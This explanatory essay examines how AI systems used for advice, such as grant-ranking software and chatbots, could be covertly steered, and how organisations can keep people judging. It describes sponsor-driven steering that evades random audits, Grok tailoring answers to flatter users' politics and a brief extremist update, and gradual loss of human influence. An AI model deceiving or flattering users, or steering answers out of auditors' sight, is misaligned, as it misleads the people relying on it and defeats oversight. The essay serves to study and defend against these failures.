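A corrupt consultant might advise five foundations, but a company that sells ranking software could serve 500 and affect them all on the same day with one change to the software's instructions. The employee who altered Grok's system prompt in May 2025 did not need anyone else's help on X to change what Grok told users there.

Foundations that use the same AI take on the same preferences, whereas their officers' tastes would have differed. Marchal and colleagues warn of epistemic "monocultures", in which everyone comes to favour the same ways of gathering information, framing problems and weighing evidence. Whoever steers the AI in a monoculture can influence many people at once.

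Scale can also hide steering from the people it affects. If each of the 500 foundations receives 200 applications, the software ranks 100,000. If it steers one ranking in 1,000, it steers 100 applications, but about four in five foundations would receive none of them and very few would receive more than one, so even the most careful officer would not see a pattern. Someone who could examine all the foundations' records together might notice that the same university had benefited 100 times.

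### Finding the steered answers

An auditor who checks a random sample of answers will usually miss steering this rare. If one answer in 1,000 is steered, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If one in 1,000 answers were steered, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, or 6,000 if she recognised a steered answer only half the time. She would also have to distinguish steered answers from ordinary mistakes. If the AI gets 5% of answers wrong by accident, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 150 ordinary mistakes and three steered answers.

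She would do much better to start by asking who might benefit. Suppose the AI steers only answers about one sponsor's products. Questions about those products make up 1% of all questions, and the AI steers a tenth of its answers to them, which is still one answer in 1,000 overall. If she asks 100 questions about those products, she should expect about ten steered answers and is almost certain to get some.

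She can then check whether the mistakes favour the sponsor. Ordinary mistakes should help the sponsor about as often as they hurt it. Of roughly 15 mistakes in this sample, about 12 would help it, and chance alone would produce 12 or more less than 2% of the time. This works even if each steered answer is defensible on its own, as long as she can say which answer a fair adviser would have given.

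Steering can also depend on who is asking. In the 2026 audit, Grok's answers about guns tended to match the position the user claimed to hold on abortion, which no other system's answers did. That looks more like flattery than a scheme, but it shows that an auditor may get different answers than a real user. A recommendation a company has planted in one person's assistant would never appear in a test from a new account. An auditor therefore has to vary the user as well as the question, or ask real users to share their answers.

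Audits can also miss short-lived changes. An auditor who tested Grok once a month at a random hour would have had about a 2% chance of catching the 16-hour update of July 2025. That update was obvious without an audit because Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but a subtler change of the same length would probably have gone unnoticed.

Chatbots' answers also vary without anyone steering them. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) notes that companies can change the model, its instructions or its sources without notice. It cites an audit by Makhortykh and colleagues, who asked three chatbots about disinformation on the war in Ukraine. Repeating a question in a new chat changed the accuracy of the answer for up to 53% of the questions. Two different answers are therefore not evidence of tampering. An auditor would need nearly 400 answers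 from before a change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot now recommends a product in 60% of answers instead of 50%.

Earlier answers are often unavailable, so auditors have to start collecting answers before they suspect anything. The *Robustness* study put two prompts to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days, collecting 600 sets of answers to compare. Published system prompts also help. *Don't Change My View* (2025), which proposes a way to audit LLMs for ideological bias, uses the system prompt that xAI deployed for Grok 4 as its neutral baseline. A published prompt is useful only if the company actually runs it, and it reveals nothing about training.

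### Do LLMs slip past people's guard?

People are usually hard to persuade, and most propaganda and advertising fails. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) offers a reason why LLMs might be more persuasive. It starts from the theory of *epistemic vigilance*, which holds that people check what others tell them for reasons to doubt it, such as the speaker's hesitation or self-interest, and tend to accept it if they find none.

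A person usually needs knowledge to speak fluently on a hard subject, and goodwill to help patiently. An LLM can easily do both, whether or not its answer is right. Maynard calls these qualities "honest non-signals", meaning that they are real but don't indicate what they would in a person. He thinks an LLM could therefore fail to arouse suspicion even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. People also ask it whether to trust a source or an argument, instead of judging that themselves.

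Maynard says that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly, and he doesn't discuss deliberate manipulation. Still, if he is right, people are not on guard against an LLM, and a manipulator who works through one can take advantage of that. The conspiracy experiments fit this, since people thought the AI that misled them was about as unbiased as the one that didn't. They also fit a simpler explanation, that people can't check a dozen factual claims during a conversation, whoever makes them.

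Other evidence fits Maynard's account less well. He expects a warning to restore vigilance. In the book experiment, the warning and labels did help people spot the promoted books, but most still chose one. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users might be more vulnerable, partly because they use AI more. Costello and colleagues found that frequent users were harder to persuade, and that better-educated people were slightly harder to persuade too.

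He acknowledges that people could learn to be wary of AI, as they did with advertising. They might learn more slowly, because an advertisement is plainly meant to sell something, while an AI answer meant to steer them looks like help.

### Many small handovers

People could also lose influence without anyone manipulating them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that ordinary incentives could slowly reduce people's influence over the main systems of society, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe even without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough.

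The 500 foundations show how such a process might begin. If each officer, short of time, checks only two of her 20 recommendations, one AI decides 90% of cases across all the foundations. Applicants learn to write what it rates highly, and fields that it rates poorly attract fewer young researchers. People and the next AI then use the record of funded projects as evidence of what good research looks like. No one has chosen this outcome, and an officer can't reverse it by overruling a few recommendations.

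*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) argues that persuasion, the handing over of mental work, and feedback loops between people and AI reinforce each other. This is plausible for manipulation in particular. If a foundation's staff have stopped judging applications, it has no independent check left, so anyone who later gains influence over the software will meet little resistance.

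Whether the handovers lead to a lasting loss depends mainly on whether people can take the work back. A foundation that dislikes its results can switch the software off next year if its staff can still tell a good application from a bad one. There is still little evidence that people lose such skills. Competition could also make it hard to stop using the software, because a foundation that reads everything itself will be slower than the rest. A catastrophe would require this to happen across most of society and go uncorrected for years. Experiments that last an afternoon can neither confirm nor refute that. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress, an assumption that may turn out to be wrong.

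### What limits the danger

Comparing an AI's answers with those of rival companies' models is a better defence against deliberate steering than against ordinary mistakes. The models share many ordinary mistakes, but a sponsor who pays one company to steer its model has not paid the competitors. If the officer's software ranks a university's projects far higher than two unrelated AIs do, she has good reason to investigate. Comparison works less well against outsiders who try to influence AIs by publishing articles, because every AI may read them.

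But competition doesn't necessarily make AI neutral. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* describes Musk posting four chatbots' answers to the question of whether America is on stolen land. Grok said no, ChatGPT and Claude said yes, and Gemini called the matter complex. Musk was using the difference to advertise Grok. People who choose an AI because it shares their politics are unlikely to consult a rival.

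Public scrutiny has also worked repeatedly. Users and reporters noticed the changes to Grok within days, xAI published its system prompts, and Microsoft stopped showing AI summaries for the failed questions NPR sent it. But we only know about the cases someone noticed, which tend to be crude or political, so we can learn little from them about how much quiet commercial steering there is.

The sources that AI is replacing can be biased too. Newspaper owners have always pushed their own views, and search engines have long sold their top places. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that unbiased information "was never really a state of affairs". Someone who moves from a partisan website to a chatbot that debunks three quarters of false stories will probably be better informed.

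A newspaper, though, prints the same front page for all its readers, so critics can see it and object. A chatbot gives each person a separate answer, which may depend on what that person has said before, and usually nobody else sees it. Likewise, the applicants who lost their places to the university's projects never see the officer's shortlist, and she has no reason to show it to anyone.

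## Arranging the work so that people still judge

Nobody outside the foundation sees the officer's shortlist, so she and her colleagues have to build any check on it into their own work. Warning her would do little, since warnings did not protect people who wrote with a biased assistant. Changing what she sees, and when, is more promising.

### Deciding what stays with people

If careful reading takes 90 minutes per application, the 20 on the shortlist and a random 30 of the rejected ones will take 75 of the officer's 120 hours. She doesn't have time to read the other 150 too, so the AI has to do the first sorting. But she can decide what it sorts by. Before the AI ranks anything, she or the trustees should decide, and write down, whether safe projects come before ambitious ones.

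Lumbroso divided the work in a similar way when he had several AI systems build a mobile app. He knew what people needed to be able to do with the app but didn't know how to build it. He left the code to the AIs, judged the result by whether people could do what he intended, and gave a reason with each correction. When the text on one screen was too small, for example, he explained that users had to be able to read it at a glance, and he could then apply the same principle to later screens.

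The officer could likewise write "no money for expansion without a comparison group, because many children read better after ten weeks anyway". The AI can also apply this reason to a health project, where patients may recover without help.

Lumbroso concedes that he is reporting his own experience and that a skilled person might have got good results with ordinary instructions. A bad written rule affects all 200 applications at once, so the officer should try her rules on some old applications first.

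### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An officer who makes the final recommendation herself may still adopt the AI's if she sees it first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to prevent this using *cognitive forcing*, an approach borrowed from medicine, where checklists and enforced pauses make doctors stop and think when they make a decision.

They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and it was wrong about a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. The table gives the share of answers that picked the right ingredient to remove:

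| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse than they would have without the AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to about 67%, so people seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad. On these rough figures, forcing is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, or if following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

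The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. But answering first does leave a record of the person's own opinion to compare with the AI's. People found the forced versions more complex to use. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more on the strictest measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%.

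People who have already formed an opinion can still be swayed by an AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, both on their own and with an AI's estimate. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own estimates had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had a weight of 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The AI's estimates pulled their answers closer whether that made the answers better or worse.

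Researchers have since adapted cognitive forcing to LLMs, which produce whole documents instead of single suggestions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before deciding whether to accept a draft, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if one step changed, and some had to do both. A control group did neither.

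People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from the controls. Participants, however, thought considering changes was more helpful.

The study's two analyses of accuracy also conflict. In the raw figures, people who looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, they gave the least accurate, with less than half the control group's odds of being right. The order of all four groups reverses, and so does the finding about which tasks were harder, yet the paper describes the two orderings as consistent. Perhaps the adjusted analysis mistakenly modelled the odds of inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, looking for assumptions helped a good deal. Until the researchers resolve the conflict, the study is weak evidence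 on whether looking for assumptions makes feedback more or less accurate.

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had participants write an essay about the four-day working week with an AI that at first would only guide them. The AI offered to write text once the essay contained a position and at least one supporting argument. Afterwards, everyone checked eight passages for errors without AI.

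These writers spent longer on their essays than people with an ordinary chatbot and said the task took more effort. But they finished checking faster, and their total time was not significantly different. To test whether the delay alone explained this, Su and colleagues gave another group the same delay regardless of what they had written. That group checked more slowly but spotted errors about as well, so the main benefit of thinking first was speed rather than accuracy. This conclusion is uncertain because the researchers recruited the delay group later instead of assigning people to it at random.

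Thinking before consulting the AI can also be the wrong choice for someone in a hurry. Su and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to an LLM helped people's critical thinking when they were short of time, but could harm it when they had enough. The officer should therefore read the shortlisted applications early in the three weeks, and write down a score and a one-sentence reason before she opens each recommendation. If she has only an afternoon left, it may be better to start with the AI's summary.

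### Pointing to a problem instead of giving the answer

An AI can also direct someone's attention without telling her what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only signalled that the moment was critical. In the rest, players had no help.

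Players who were given the move did better at that point, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the moves that followed. Players who got only the signal improved less at first but played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none.

Expert players apparently still gained more from being given the move than from a signal that the moment was critical, which provided over 70% of that benefit. Novices gained less from the signals, because knowing that a moment is critical doesn't help much if you can't find the right move. Poulidis and colleagues also point out that signals take time to act on. A pilot about to collide with another aircraft, for example, needs an instruction.

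One plausible reason players did worse after receiving a move is that they stopped thinking. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes a participant who said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

The second explanation is that the best move may lead to a position the player can't handle. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) points out that a strong chess program chooses each move on the assumption that perfect play will follow. The paper proposes recommending the move that works best given how people actually play. If this explanation is right, a better recommendation might help as much as a signal. For example, an AI might advise the officer to fund a risky project in stages, which would be good advice if her foundation had the staff to monitor each stage, but it doesn't.

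For the reading programme, a signal might be "Check the evaluation on page 22", while a recommendation would be "Refuse". If the signal is a false alarm, the officer loses a few minutes. But as with flagged applications, she may neglect whatever the signal doesn't point to. An AI that ranks grant applications is also much worse than a chess program at identifying the critical points. Signals suit an experienced officer with time to follow them up. A new colleague may also need the recommendation, after he has written down his own.

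### Requiring sources and reasons she can check

If the AI does give a recommendation, the officer should ask what supports it. An explanation alone may not help her. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In a 2025 study of LLMs, explanations also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency in the explanation.

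A source helps only if someone opens it, and hardly anyone clicked on the links in Google's AI summaries. The officer can require a page number and a short quotation for every factual claim, so that she can find the passage in the file in seconds. She should then open a few sources at random for each application, though this won't reveal what the recommendation leaves out.

Reasons are harder to check than facts. Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it. If an AI recommends refusing an application only because "the evidence is weak", the officer has nothing specific to test. If it says it would have recommended an award had there been a comparison group, she can add one to a copy of the application and run it again. If the AI still recommends refusal, its stated reason did not decide the matter, or at least not alone.

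The same requirement should apply to people. If the officer overrules the AI, she should write down what would have changed her mind. Lumbroso describes a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a risk score for each offender and could depart from its suggestion. Their use of this discretion followed racial patterns. The system did not ensure that judges recorded their reasons in a form anyone could assess, so the patterns emerged only when researchers later analysed the sentences together.

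This method takes time, and people can invent conditions as easily as reasons, though an invented condition can at least fail a test. Most of Lumbroso's evidence that the method works in practice comes from his own projects, so a foundation should try it on its most expensive decisions before requiring it for all of them.

### Getting an independent second view

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining people with an AI. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, the person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers recombined more than 41,000 judgements from ten existing datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and online reviews, rather than running a new trial.

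Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When people disagreed with a correct AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In 71% of such cases, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer gave the same answer as the AI.

Separate judgement was about 10 points more accurate than the usual arrangement when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. People and the AI often made the same mistakes, so when the AI was wrong, the second person sided with it more than half the time. If those figures held at any level of AI accuracy, separate judgement would be the better choice whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. In these datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time.

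The people in these datasets were also unusually hard to sway. When a wrong AI contradicted them, they ignored it 80% of the time. In Shaw and Nave's first chatbot experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong answers. Where people defer that readily, judging separately might protect them from a wrong AI instead of leaving them worse off.

The main cost is the second person's time, because between 22% and 49% of cases needed one. Suppose again that the officer is right about 70% of applications and the AI about 90%, with independent errors. They agree and are right on 63% of applications, and disagree on 34%, or about 7 of the 20 on the shortlist. If a colleague who settles the disagreements is right with probability *t*, the share of correct decisions is

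0.63 + 0.34 · *t*.

If the colleague is no better than the officer, they get 87% right, which is less than the 90% they would get by always following the AI. To beat the AI alone, the colleague has to be right more than 79% of the time. Berger et al. sensibly suggest giving this role to the most experienced staff. But the foundation might accept a small loss of accuracy, because a sponsor who can steer the AI can't steer a colleague who works from the application rather than the AI's summary.

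If no colleague is free, the officer could have two AIs argue opposite sides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories the human judges had not read. Two AIs with access to the story argued for different answers and could quote from it. Judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people already had opinions. People judged the claims more accurately after hearing two opposed AIs than after talking to a single AI. Those with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics.

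Debate works best when one side is right and the judge can recognise a good rebuttal or confirm a quotation. The officer's decisions often have no right answer of that kind, and a debate can make a weak case look as strong as the opposing one. Two copies of the same AI may also overlook the same thing. If neither mentions that a third school dropped out of the pilot, she will hear only about the other two. She should use debate to find points to look up in the application, not just to pick a winner.

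### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

The foundation can plant errors in AI outputs to estimate what share of the AI's mistakes its officers catch, since none of these arrangements measures that. Suppose a colleague collects 400 outputs, such as summaries and draft letters, and puts one error into each of 20 of them. The officers review all 400 as usual and catch 9 of the 20 errors, or 45%. With only 20 planted errors, their true rate could be from about 26% to 66% (at 95% confidence).

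The other 380 outputs will contain errors that nobody planted. If 19 of them are wrong and the officers catch 45% of those too, about 10 will go unnoticed (19 × 0.55). The number could be between 6 and 14, because the catch rate is uncertain.

The foundation can estimate the number of real errors without knowing that there are 19. If its officers find 9 and usually catch 45%, there were probably about 20 to begin with (9/0.45). Without the planted errors, the foundation would know only that they had found 9, and might assume that was nearly all of them.

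It should also count false alarms, because an officer who rejects everything will catch all 20 planted errors. Ideally the colleague would confirm that some of the outputs are correct, to see how often the officers reject them.

The test can easily make reviewers look better than they are, for several reasons:

- The colleague can plant only errors he has thought of, and real ones may be subtler. If the officers catch 45% of the planted errors but only 20% of the real ones, about 15 of the 19 will pass.
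- Planting 20 errors doubles the error rate from 5% to nearly 10%. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the officers may do worse in an ordinary week.
- Officers who know that a test is under way will probably concentrate harder.
- A steered ranking may contain no false statement for anyone to catch. A prejudice that everyone at the foundation shares with the AI won't look like an error at all.

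The colleague can reduce the first problem by varying the errors he plants. Su and colleagues used two kinds in their checking task: passages that misreported a source and passages that drew a conclusion the source didn't support. The foundation could also plant omissions, such as leaving out that a study had no comparison group or dropping a "may" or "perhaps". Officers who catch every wrong number but miss every omission need a different remedy from officers who catch half of each.

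The foundation could also use planted errors to compare arrangements, by having officers review some outputs with the AI's recommendation visible and others without it, then comparing the catch rates. It would need about 100 planted errors under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 45% to 65%, so a small foundation would have to combine results from several funding rounds. The colleague who plants the errors has to keep a list of them and remove every one before the letters go out.

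### Standards for AI and the people who contest it

A foundation can test its own reviewers but has little influence over how developers build AI. Marchal and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI systems, propose standards for systems that supply knowledge. Such a system should demonstrate competence, make claims that others can test and refute, and show the habits of a good inquirer. They also want technical records of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience. A developer could use these standards to improve its products, but someone else has to check whether a system meets them.

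*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* gives a reason to doubt that any central authority can do this checking. It argues that people who build AI to find and suppress misinformation face a circular problem. To know that the AI flags the right claims, they have to know that its method is reliable, which they can't know without already knowing that it flags the right claims.

They could rely on expert consensus to get out of the circle, but the paper argues that this covers too few questions. Experts agree firmly on matters such as the structure of DNA, while political disputes usually concern questions that still divide them. Experts may also agree for practical reasons, such as having to advise a government as a group, rather than because each of them finds the evidence convincing.

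The paper favours relying on people who carry information from experts to the public and challenge each other's claims. AI would be one more participant, with no special authority. The paper doesn't assume that free speech alone will correct misinformation, and it accepts that teaching every citizen to spot it could overburden people. It suggests that rival intermediaries could do much of this work for them.

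The problem is less circular than the paper suggests, because some checks don't depend on the AI. People can test it with planted errors, or compare its predictions with what later happens. The paper argues that developers can test only a small sample of an AI's decisions, and that good results may not carry over to other subjects. This is a good reason not to give one AI the final decision, but it doesn't show that people with rival views do better. They are slower than an AI, and their disagreements are a weak check if they all consult the same chatbot first. Records of where information came from would help by giving people something specific to dispute.

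Applicants could contest the foundation's decisions in the same way. Australia's AI Ethics Framework includes *contestability*, the chance to challenge an AI's decision, among its core principles. If the foundation tells a rejected applicant that an AI found no comparison group in his proposal, he can point to one on page 24. Answering replies takes time, and some applicants will object to everything. But applicants know their own proposals best, and together they can check all 180 rejected files. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry that people who delegate to an LLM may have no recourse when it is wrong, whereas a human adviser has professional responsibilities. A right of reply to a named officer would restore some recourse.

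### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for manipulation and oversight. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

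The distortion can be either the objective of the technique or its effect, so the legal definition is broader than that of philosophers who hold that manipulation is always intentional. But the law also requires significant harm, so a chatbot that talks someone into buying a sponsored novel would hardly qualify. It is less clear whether the law covers the university that pays to move its applications up the officer's list. The Act covers harm to people other than the one deceived, so harm to the applicants who lost their places might count, but regulators and courts would have to decide whether losing a grant is significant enough.

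The oversight rules apply to AI that the Act classes as high-risk, which includes software for screening job applicants but probably not a private foundation's grant rankings. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review gives these dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

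Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard if recruiters have only attended a training session. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An employer could adopt the same rule for rejecting job applicants, although the Act doesn't require it. It could also plant some errors to see whether its recruiters notice them.
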